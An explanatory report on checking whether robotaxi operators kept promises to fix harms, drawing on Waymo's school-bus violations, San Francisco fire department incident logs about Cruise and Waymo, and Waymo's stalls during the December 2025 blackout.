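# Verifying operator promises to fix known harms from deployed AI systems

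## What counts as keeping a promise to fix an AI system

On 5 November 2025 Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, assured the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas that it had updated its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. Fifteen days later, Austin ISD replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses five more times since the assurance.

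Companies that run AI systems in public make promises like this regularly. The operator is the company that runs the system and can change it. The affected parties are the people the system harms or hinders, and often they are not customers: nobody on an Austin school bus had ordered a taxi. Fire departments have had promises about robotaxis (cars that carry passengers with no human driver) blocking their engines, and other people have had them about advertising systems, image generators and chatbots. Whether the operator kept its promise comes down to four questions:

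1. Was the promise specific enough to fail?
2. Did the operator deliver the change?
3. Did the harm fall because of the change?
4. Did the improvement last?

Waymo's assurance was not very specific. Its letter referred to "certain software updates" to improve performance around school buses, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That wording did not define what level of performance would count as failure, and the district and Waymo then judged the same cars by different standards. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, so a single new violation was enough to show that the fix had failed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Vishay Nihalani, who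 directs product management operations at Waymo, told ABC News in remarks carried by Good Morning America: "I don't think people should expect perfection."

Both standards are defensible, but a fleet could meet one and fail the other in the same two weeks. It could illegally pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do and still break the law five times. If Waymo had instead promised fewer than one illegal passing for every 1,000 stopped buses its cars met from 1 December, anyone who knew the number of illegal passings and the number of stopped buses could tell whether it had broken that promise.

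### Why a delivered fix may not work

Delivery is usually the easiest of the four to establish, at least for the operator. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall, a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that a product has a safety defect and that the company will remedy it. According to the filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The assurance to Austin therefore went out on the day the rollout began, and some of the five later violations may have involved cars still running the old version. If so, those violations count against the timing of the promise more than against the software.

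A fix is effective if it reduces the harm, and proof that it was delivered doesn't show that it did. Engineers fix the cause they have found, but the same harm may have other causes. Waymo's update addressed its cars' tendency to move off to avoid blocking a bus. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the incident.

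Harm can also fall when the fix has done nothing. Robotaxis stop passing school buses every summer because the buses stop running, whatever software the cars use. The same would happen if an operator kept its cars away from schools for a month. This restriction may be a sensible interim remedy, and it protects children while it lasts, but it doesn't show whether the new software works.

A fix needs a separate check that it lasts, because operators keep changing the software. Waymo traced its school bus problem to an August 2025 release that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The features that misfired were already in the cars, but the fault appeared only after that release. A later release could undo a good fix in the same way, even if nobody changed the code for buses.

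### Who holds the evidence

A school bus driver who sees a robotaxi pass the stopped bus knows where and when it happened and roughly what the car did. The operator also knows which software version the car was running, what its sensors picked up, whether a remote worker stepped in, and how many other buses the fleet waited for correctly that week. NHTSA asked for nearly all of this when it investigated Waymo. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and, for every incident, the exact software version, video starting at least 30 seconds beforehand, recordings of any remote assistance, and an explanation of the car's decision.

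Operators may also know of incidents that nobody else has noticed. Waymo dated the first known case of its bus problem to 22 September 2025. It found that case by monitoring its own fleet, and no one had issued a citation for it.

Affected parties have much less information to work with. City of Austin staff compile a public log of incidents involving driverless vehicles from other city departments and from residents' calls to the 311 service line. They do not validate the reports, and they warn that the log may miss events. By spring 2026 it held 248 reports going back to 2023, according to the Austin Chronicle. Such a log is good evidence that a problem exists, but it can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't count the times a driverless car encountered an ambulance or a police officer without a problem.

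Even the size of the fleet can be hard for outsiders to learn. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's school bus investigation in October 2025, estimated that 2,000 vehicles carried the system. Waymo's recall two months later covered 3,067. Growth may explain part of the gap, but a school district calculating a rate would have started from a number about a third too low.

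### What a count of incidents can show

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive in a given period:

reports = encounters × rate × share reported

Encounters are the exposure, meaning the occasions on which the harm could have happened. For a robotaxi and a school bus that is each meeting with a stopped bus; for an image generator it is each request, and for a chatbot each conversation. The rate is the chance of harm per encounter, and it is the only one of the three that a better system changes directly. The share reported depends on who is watching and whether they bother to write in. All the numbers in this table are invented:

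| Case | Encounters | Rate | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Fix works, fleet triples | 6,000 | 0.67% | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Fix fails, more people report | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Fix halves the rate, more people report | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Fix fails, people tire of reporting | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 15% | 6 |

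If the fleet triples and there are twelve reports both before and after the fix, the rate per vehicle has dropped by two thirds. The same counts would mean no improvement if the fleet and reporting had stayed the same. Fleets do grow fast enough to affect this comparison. Another recall of the same Waymo driving system, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in June, covered up to 3,871 units, about a quarter more than the school bus recall six months earlier.

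The invented district had 40 illegal passings before the fix and 40 after it, so the street outside the school was no safer even though the software had improved. An operator that wants credit for its engineering will quote the rate, and a school district will quote the count. Both will be right, so a promise should say which measure it is about. A tripled fleet also doesn't guarantee tripled exposure. If the operator sends all the new cars to another city, encounters in the first city stay the same and the twelve later reports mean no progress there.

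Changes in reporting are harder to spot because the count doesn't show them. In the invented table, a failed fix appears to halve the harm when people stop bothering to complain, and to double it when a news story prompts them to start. In a real case from Austin, the school district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), so a chart of their reports would have stayed at zero. The district found the violations in footage from its bus cameras, which it reviewed only after hearing of an incident in Atlanta.

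The usual way to make incident counts comparable before and after a fix is to look for incidents in the same way both times. A district can review the footage from every bus using the same method, and a tester can send an image generator the same requests again. Even then, small counts vary by chance. If nothing changes and 20 incidents fall at random across two equal periods, the later period gets eight or fewer about one time in four, so a drop from 12 to 8 is weak evidence that the fix worked.

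### When no incident has occurred since the fix

Operators often point to a clean record, and a clean record has an exact statistical reading. Suppose each encounter carries the same chance p of an incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through one encounter without an incident is 1 − p, and through n of them it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would turn up only 5% of the time:

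(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound on p is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications, and gave it for n above 30. The same rule applies to fixes for AI systems. Suppose the hypothetical cars, which used to pass 2% of the stopped buses they met, now meet 300 and pass none. The bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is decent evidence that the rate has at least halved. If they had met only 50 and passed none, the bound would be 6%, three times the old rate. Cars that had not been fixed would pass none of 50 buses more than a third of the time.

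The rule of three assumes that every incident is observed. If observers catch only 30% of incidents, zero reports in n encounters puts the upper bound at about 10/n, so 300 encounters without a report are consistent with an incident rate of up to 3.3% rather than 1%. The rule also assumes that encounters are independent, which may not hold for software. A fault that occurs only at one awkward junction will not appear in 300 encounters elsewhere.

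In November 2026, Waymo stated that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That may well reflect a real improvement. Putting an upper bound on the remaining rate of illegal passing would require the number of stopped buses the cars met in those months, which included the summer holidays, and an estimate of how often an illegal passing leads to a citation. The bound would stay above zero however many buses the cars met, so no record can confirm an operator's promise that a harm will never happen again, though a single recurrence would break it.

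### Who can demand the evidence, and who can order a change

NHTSA can compel an operator to hand over records, and refusal carries civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. It also oversees recalls and can open a recall query to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Operators of driverless cars must routinely send it data on collisions, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The NTSB determines the probable cause of accidents and issues safety recommendations, which operators can decline.

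Two California agencies license robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars and can restrict where they drive. For example, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises companies to carry passengers in driverless cars, but an operator also needs the DMV's permit, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

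Cities, fire departments and school districts, which encounter the harm first, have little of this power. The Texas Transportation Code's *Prohibitions on Regulation of the Operation of Automated Motor Vehicles* (2017) bars local governments from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of driverless vehicles. The state's motor vehicle department can suspend or revoke an operator's authorisation, while Austin can collect reports, pass them on and lobby. In a November 2025 letter, the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses run, and it was still asking in mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

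Californian cities are in much the same position. In September 2026, two San Diego councilmembers called on officials to restore local control over driverless cars (ABC 10 News, *San Diego City councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and local transport officials were making the same case two months later (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). This will change somewhat in July 2028, when a state law that the governor signed in September 2026 will let cities and counties take legal action against companies that break new rules on emergency response (San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). Until then, a Californian fire chief who wants a robotaxi company to change something mostly has to ask the company or persuade a state agency to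 require the change.

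## San Francisco's fire department and its log of robotaxi incidents, 2022–2024

At 4:06 a.m. on 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have steered round it, but an oncoming driverless car stopped alongside the truck. The engine was stuck until the rubbish collector ran back and moved the truck. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company and at the time Waymo's main rival.

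The engine's officer reported this on an "Unusual Occurrence" form. An officer writes a short numbered account on the form and sends it up the chain of command, where each superior can add a note. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* file holds the robotaxi forms from April 2022 to August 2023, including these notes. A superior wrote on the first form that the cars were "becoming a nuisance". Two months later, a driverless car stopped in front of hoses full of water at a working fire, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. A senior officer asked colleagues to tell Cruise how serious this was.

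### What the forms recorded

Some of the incidents were trivial. In April 2023 a Cruise car drove through the jet of water at a hose drill outside a fire station, and nothing was damaged. Other incidents could have killed someone. On 14 July a Cruise car stopped outside an occupied apartment building while fire was blowing out of a top-floor window. The car blocked both places where Truck 5 could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then gave up on the ladder and parked on the far side of the street. A month earlier a Waymo car had stopped on a narrow street in front of a rescue crew on a medical call. The crew had to back out and take another route, losing about four minutes.

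After a storm on 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape that firefighters had strung across Clay Street. Their roof sensors snagged a fallen trolley-bus wire, and the cars kept going uphill until the tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power. The reporting officer clearly described the required fix, writing that the cars needed to recognise caution tape and warning boards.

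On 26 April firefighters on Pine Street pounded on the windows of a Cruise car that had stopped too close to their engine. A remote worker apologised for the "inconvenience", but the car still didn't move straight away. A senior officer wrote on the incident form that "many more incidents" were going unreported and that battalion chiefs should make sure crews reported them. From then on, better reporting would account for part of any rise in logged incidents. Mission Local (2023), the news site that first published a batch of the forms, likewise wrote that the incidents were happening more often, crews were documenting them more often, or both.

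In June 2023 the department replaced the general form with one headed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The most likely reason is in the April note, whose writer wanted a more accurate picture to show the companies and "powers that be". The new form had boxes for the operator, the number of cars, their licence plates, whether the crew had contacted the company and how long it took to respond. Crews often left these details out when they described incidents in their own words. For example, when a driverless car trapped Engine 36 in its station on 4 May, the report didn't name the company. The new boxes had problems too. One officer entered "1 Day" as the response time for an incident that lasted three or four minutes, because a Waymo representative had rung back the next afternoon.

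### How many incidents there were

Mission Local had about 15 forms at the start of May 2023. By late June the department had counted 39 incidents that year, according to SFist (2023), citing the Los Angeles Times. At a CPUC hearing on 7 August, the city said there had been about 50, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, raised this to 55 because five more reports had come in over the weekend. A second Mission Local (2023) article published all 55.

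These numbers aren't directly comparable. The first is the number of forms that a news site had obtained, so the rise from 15 to 39 doesn't show that incidents more than doubled in eight weeks. Accounts also differ on when the count of 55 began. Kerr, in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, put the incidents in the previous six months, while Mission Local's report of the hearing gave the period as "the past year and change". The difference is small because only three incidents in the department's file date from 2022.

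The file runs on to 21 August 2023. Crews filed eight incidents twice, and without the repeats it describes 68. That matches the count of at least 68 in Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*. Cruise accounts for 46 of them and Waymo for 21, and one report names no company. From March, when reports became regular, they break down like this:

| 2023 | Cruise | Waymo | Company not named |
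|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| April | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| May | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| June | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| July | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| August, to the 21st | 15 | 4 | 0 |

Whether Cruise's cars were worse than Waymo's depends on how far each fleet drove. Cruise told the CPUC that it had driven about ten times as many driverless miles in the city as all other companies together. If so, Waymo's cars drew several times more reports per mile than Cruise's. Insurance Journal (2024) reported state figures for driverless testing across California in 2023, in which Cruise drove 63% of the miles and Waymo 36%. By those figures, the two companies had about the same number of reports per mile.

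The City and County of San Francisco also kept a much broader tally. Its slides for the hearing, *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), listed almost 600 reported incidents since driverless service began and called this "likely a fraction" of the true number. The reports came from residents, bus drivers, city staff and firefighters, and included erratic driving and illegal manoeuvres, although people often describe all 600 as unexpected stops. *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that city agencies had documented at least 92 incidents between late May and December 2022, so most of the 600 came later, as the fleets grew.

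### What the companies counted

When the CPUC asked the city how many unexpected stops there had been and how many had impeded first responders, the city replied that it didn't know because the companies did not disclose the numbers. Its slides included pages from Cruise's answers to federal regulators with the figures blacked out. Nicholson complained of "zero transparency". State regulators weren't collecting the data either. That September, Nancy Pelosi and another member of Congress asked NHTSA to gather more of it, and Cruise responded that it already followed the reporting rules (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). Those rules didn't require companies to report blocking a fire engine, so Cruise could have complied with them and the data could still be missing.

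The companies did bring some numbers to the hearing, which appear in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023):

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2023 | 1 January to 18 July | 1 January to 30 June |
| Trips covered | All driverless trips in the city | Only trips serving public riders |
| Stranded cars that someone had to retrieve | 177 | 58 |
| Of these, cases with first responders | 2 | 4 |
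| Trend | One per 11,500 miles overall, one per 30,000 in June | 80% fewer per mile in June than earlier in the year |

Commissioner Darcie Houck asked the companies to reconcile their handful of cases with the fire department's much longer list. Prashanthi Raman of Cruise answered that most stops are a proper precaution. Raman also said the company had written its own definition at short notice and hadn't had time to check every record by hand.

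The definition explains most of the gap. Cruise and Waymo counted cars that got stuck and needed a person to come and retrieve or restart them. The car that blocked Truck 5's ladder drove away by itself once the truck had moved, so it wouldn't have counted. Julia Friedlander, who managed automated driving policy for the city's transport agency, told the commission that she had recently gone through a few incidents with the companies and that none fit the companies' categories.

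Waymo said its stranded-car rate dropped by 80% in June, but the fire department recorded eight incidents with Waymo cars that month, the most of any month in its file. The new form may have prompted some of those reports, although reports about Cruise didn't rise. Eight is also a small number, and the count fell to one in July. Still, Waymo's stranded-car rate could really have fallen without firefighters noticing any difference.

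Cruise's better defense was that its cars rarely had trouble at emergency scenes. It said they had encountered 168,000 such scenes by mid-July and had got through 98 to 99% of them without help, and that remote assistance had resolved all but 17 of the rest. Even if all 50 of the city's reports had been about Cruise, that would be about one report for every 3,400 scenes. If incidents were underreported, the true rate would be higher, but interference would still be rare per encounter.

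The same numbers mean that remote staff had to step in at between 1,700 and 3,400 scenes, and the fire department's forms show that this could take ten minutes. Cruise also counted scenes broadly. Its figures imply one every 12 or 13 miles, whereas Waymo said its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. San Francisco is busier than Waymo's other territory in Phoenix, but that probably doesn't account for an eightfold difference. Nicholson took little comfort in a low rate. She told the commissioners that fifty-five incidents might not sound like many, but "if it's your family, it's a lot."

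### What the companies said they would change

The operators' promises were often too vague to break. In January 2023 the county transportation authority told Fortune (2023) that Cruise had made "some efforts" to address unplanned stops but that reports of blocked lanes continued. In May Cruise told Mission Local that it was "constantly improving our technology".

Waymo was a little more definite at the August hearing. Rob Patrick, who ran its work with first responders, said his team had gone through the fire department's list of incidents with the department's leaders and shown them how later software changes would make similar incidents less likely. His colleague David Margines was confident that in most of the 58 cases a car with the latest software would not have stopped, or would have started moving again without a visit. Both were claiming that Waymo had delivered a fix and expected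 it to work, but neither gave a target that the fire department could have held the company to.

Cruise traced about 17% of its stranded cars to remote staff who had ordered a stop too soon, and said that better training and decision trees would address the problem. The promise was specific, but only Cruise could see whether the share fell.

Both companies also offered to train firefighters. Waymo had already trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters, and Cruise was planning a joint exercise with the fire department. Darius Luttropp, the department's deputy chief for operations, said it was the companies that "need to be trained on how to interact with us". The city wanted the cars to get better at recognising tape, cones and wires, and the companies to fence off emergency sites faster. It also wanted firefighters to help evaluate the improvements, at the companies' expense.

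A few weeks later Luttropp gave Understanding AI three requests that an outsider could check:

- **Manual control.** Firefighters wanted to be able to drive a stalled car away. Both companies already had a procedure for this, but Cruise's guide encouraged crews to ring a toll-free number first, and the department doesn't issue its firefighters with mobile phones.
- **Talking to remote staff from outside the car.** Waymo was experimenting with audio alerts that people could hear from the street, which is only half of a conversation.
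- **Automatic warnings about emergency sites.** Waymo had a system in Phoenix and was working on one for San Francisco. Cruise's representative mentioned no such plan.

The fire department's forms contain some evidence on whether firefighters could move a stopped Waymo car themselves. On 9 May a Waymo attendant told a firefighter outside Station 5 that neither of them could move the car that was blocking a truck. On 5 August a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, and firefighters got in, switched it to manual and drove it clear. That one success doesn't show that crews could do so reliably. Waymo said it had built the manual takeover feature years earlier for crews in Phoenix, so the problem in San Francisco seems to have been getting access to it in time.

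### When Cruise disputed a report

The most serious allegation in the log concerns the night of 14 August 2023, when a city bus hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. An ambulance crew reported that two stationary Cruise cars had blocked the two right-hand lanes and delayed the crew's departure with the patient. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital, and the crew reported that the delay had contributed to a poor outcome.

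Cruise denied it and showed its footage to Understanding AI. The two cars were in the same lane, and other traffic squeezed past on the right throughout. The front car left before the paramedics had loaded the patient. The rear car stayed for about another minute, until the fire engine backed up to let the ambulance through. That car was stuck for more than six minutes in total. The fire department later said that its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a minute's delay would probably have made no difference to someone so badly hurt.

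The crew was right that a Cruise car had been in the way, but wrong about the lanes and probably wrong about the consequences. People writing from memory after a night like that will make mistakes, and the mistakes will stay in the log if nobody checks it. Correcting this one required Cruise's own video, which the company released in a case where it helped the company. The department had no way to get the footage for the other 67 entries.

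### The vote, and the end of Cruise's service

Fortune (2023) reported that on 10 August, three days after the hearing, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let both companies expand. When the City and County of San Francisco asked the commission to put the decision on hold, it noted that the companies could now charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. At the hearing, Friedlander had suggested allowing expansion once the number of incidents had started to go down. That would have made the permit depend on whether the fixes worked. It would also have given the companies a reason to contest every report and let the fire department delay expansion by filing more.

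A week later, on the night of 17 August, a fire engine on an emergency call hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe. Another Cruise car crashed elsewhere in the city the same night, according to KQED. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and the company agreed at once (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*).

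Cruise's promise to halve its fleet was the easiest of its promises to check. The Frisc reported limits of 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Eleven days earlier, Cruise had told the CPUC that it was running about 100 by day and 300 by night, so the limits did halve the fleet. This interim remedy reduced exposure but did not change how the cars drove. In the early hours of 21 August, one Cruise car blocked a fire truck in its station, and another ran over a hose at a vehicle fire and then obstructed a side street for about 45 minutes. Neither incident broke the promise, which covered only the number of cars.

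On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

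### Why the 2024 fall in incidents proves little

The following year the fire department gave the San Francisco Chronicle data showing that robotaxis were obstructing its vehicles less often. The Verge's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributed most of the decline to the grounding of Cruise's fleet, and the earlier forms support this. Cruise was involved in about two thirds of the incidents in the department's file and in 15 of the 19 from August 2023. Taking its cars off the road should therefore have cut the total by roughly two thirds to four fifths, even without any software changes.

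That leaves open whether Waymo's fixes worked, which could be answered only with a count of Waymo's incidents alone, adjusted for how much it drove and for changes in reporting. Waymo was certainly driving more. The California Public Utilities Commission recorded over two million driverless miles in the three months to May 2024, when Cruise was no longer contributing any. By the previous August, Waymo had driven about three million in all its cities since it began. If its incidents in San Francisco held steady over that period, its rate per mile probably fell a good deal, and the software may be part of the reason.

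Waymo did become more open. In a November 2024 comment to the county transportation authority, Waymo (2024) said that it now published its mileage and unredacted copies of its federal collision reports, which went beyond what regulators required. It also reported 81% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over 25 million miles. These figures are useful evidence about crashes, but they don't count incidents without a collision, such as a car sitting in front of a fire station for eight minutes. City officials were complaining about Waymo's cars again in 2026.

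### What became of Cruise's promises

In 2024 Cruise reached two federal settlements for leaving the dragging out of its reports of the October crash. In September it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, for at least two years, to tell the agency how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove, summarise its software updates, and report traffic violations. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

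The NHTSA terms would have supplied much of the information San Francisco lacked in 2023. With mileage, software changes and violations reported together, a regulator could have begun to check whether a given update had made the cars behave better. But Cruise had not resumed driverless rides for the public, and on 10 December 2024, ten weeks after the NHTSA settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

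Taking Cruise's cars off the road worked better for firefighters than any software update, because the cars could no longer block fire engines. It also means nobody will ever know whether software updates would have made them stop at caution tape, or whether better-trained remote staff would have moved them sooner. The settlements could still punish the company for what it had concealed, but they couldn't produce evidence about a fleet that no longer carried passengers. The fire department was left with one robotaxi company to ask for changes.

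## Waymo's promises after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the local power company, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. By early evening, Waymo's cars were stopped in junctions across the city with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of them was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later, but Lurie kept texting for roughly three hours.

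SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services that day. It said they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors that her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

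SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. In answers to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by the city's count. Waymo added that some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving, not by dark traffic lights.

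### How dark traffic lights stopped the cars

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction until someone answers. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

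The first traffic lights went dark around noon, and Waymo reported no notable trouble for the next five hours, but Carroll told the supervisors that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Waymo and Carroll agree that at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and cars sat at junctions waiting for them.

Queues like this grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait five minutes. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. At 19 requests a minute, there would be almost no queue. This could explain how the cars coped all afternoon and then failed within an hour. It also means that a fix only has to keep requests below the rate staff can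 handle, rather than eliminate them.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). If staffing was similar in December and Waymo had assigned all 70 to the blackout area, each would have had about 12 cars there. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

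A Waymo spokesperson also blamed poor local connectivity for the late confirmations, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). More staff would not have prevented delays caused by poor connectivity, because a car that can't reach remote assistance will wait however many people are on duty.

### What Waymo promised

Waymo made its first promises on 23 December, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). It added more in its CPUC filing of 30 January 2026 and at a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March. None of the promises had a numerical target or a future deadline. The most specific ones described changes that Waymo said it was making or had already made.

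| Promise | First made | Specific enough to fail? | Date for delivery | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell cars about a regional outage so they cross dark junctions more decisively | 23 December | Yes | None at first; in place by 30 January | Delivered, by Waymo's account |
| Alert staff when requests about dark lights surge | 30 January | Yes | Already in place | Delivered, by Waymo's account |
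| Keep a line of communication open during large events | 2 March | Partly; no answering time | Already in place | Delivered, with some support from the city |
| Give hotline dispatchers more training | 2 March | No | None | Not checkable |
| Sort operational problems by priority (triage) | 2 March | No | None | Not checkable |
| Improve emergency protocols and coordinate with the mayor's team | 23 December | No | None | Not checkable |
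| Keep updating the training of first responders | 23 December | No | None | Not checkable |
| Expand staffing | 2 March | No | Waymo declined to give one | Not checkable |

No row is marked "not delivered", largely because five of the eight promises were too vague to break. For example, Waymo would have kept its promise to train its hotline dispatchers whether it trained them for an hour or a month. It had already trained more than 25,000 first responders by the time of the blackout, so its promise to keep updating that training committed it to little new. A more specific promise, such as answering 95% of hotline calls within a minute, would have been easy to check because the city's dispatchers know how long they wait.

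The staffing promise is the least definite. At the end of the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called it, said he hoped Waymo would live up to its "commitments to expand staffing". The company would not say when its capacity would grow. Questioning at the hearing also covered the possibility of paying workers from companies such as DoorDash, the food delivery service, to help stalled cars. That might get a car moved sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the queue for remote assistance.

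### What Waymo declined to disclose

Waymo at first refused to say how often its cars had stopped. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, it claimed that the number was confidential and would say only that its cars had obstructed a small number of first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the judge reprimanded the company for this. Three weeks later Waymo published the number, 1,593. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it still claimed the right to keep the same data confidential in its quarterly reports.

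The quarterly data are more useful for checking a fix than the figure for the night of the blackout. They could show how often cars stopped for two minutes or longer before and after the software changes, and dividing by miles driven would show whether the rate had fallen. The CPUC can make that comparison if it has the reports, but a fire chief or a city supervisor can't.

The CPUC had also asked how long the stops lasted and whether there were passengers in the cars. Waymo answered neither question directly. It gave no durations, and on passengers it described only how it generally helps them get out. SFTWA, which represents the city's taxi drivers, told the commission that Waymo's answers fell short. Since each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours together. This figure is a poor measure of harm because it counts every stop as two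 minutes, and so would count a 40-minute obstruction of an ambulance the same as a short wait at a junction.

At the hearing in March, the supervisors again tried to get answers, but Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff the company had relative to its fleet, or when it would add capacity. The staffing ratio can now be estimated at roughly one worker for every 43 cars, based on Waymo's own figures of about 70 workers and more than 3,000 cars. Those figures don't show how many extra people Waymo could call in during an emergency, which would be more useful for predicting how it would handle another blackout.

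Waymo told the CPUC that it could not speculate about what first responders had experienced, and that it knew of two cases in which they had moved its cars themselves. This count leaves out any crew that waited behind a Waymo car or drove round it. In 2023 the company's counts of stranded cars had missed many of the San Francisco fire department's complaints for much the same reason. In its reply to the CPUC, the city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), identified three events that had affected the fire response but acknowledged limits in the city's records. It also asked for the companies' emergency plans.

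### Whether the cars can now handle a blackout

Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company could now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage. When cars then came to dark traffic lights, he said, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In a filing to the CPUC a month earlier, Waymo had claimed only that marking a region as blacked out would reduce the number of requests for remote assistance.

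The change is a sensible response to the cause that Waymo found. If it removes even a moderate share of the requests, it could prevent the queue from forming. But Waymo introduced the checks because a car might wrongly drive into a junction, so a fleet that checks less often may make more mistakes at crossings even as it blocks fewer streets. Anyone judging the fix would want to know about both effects.

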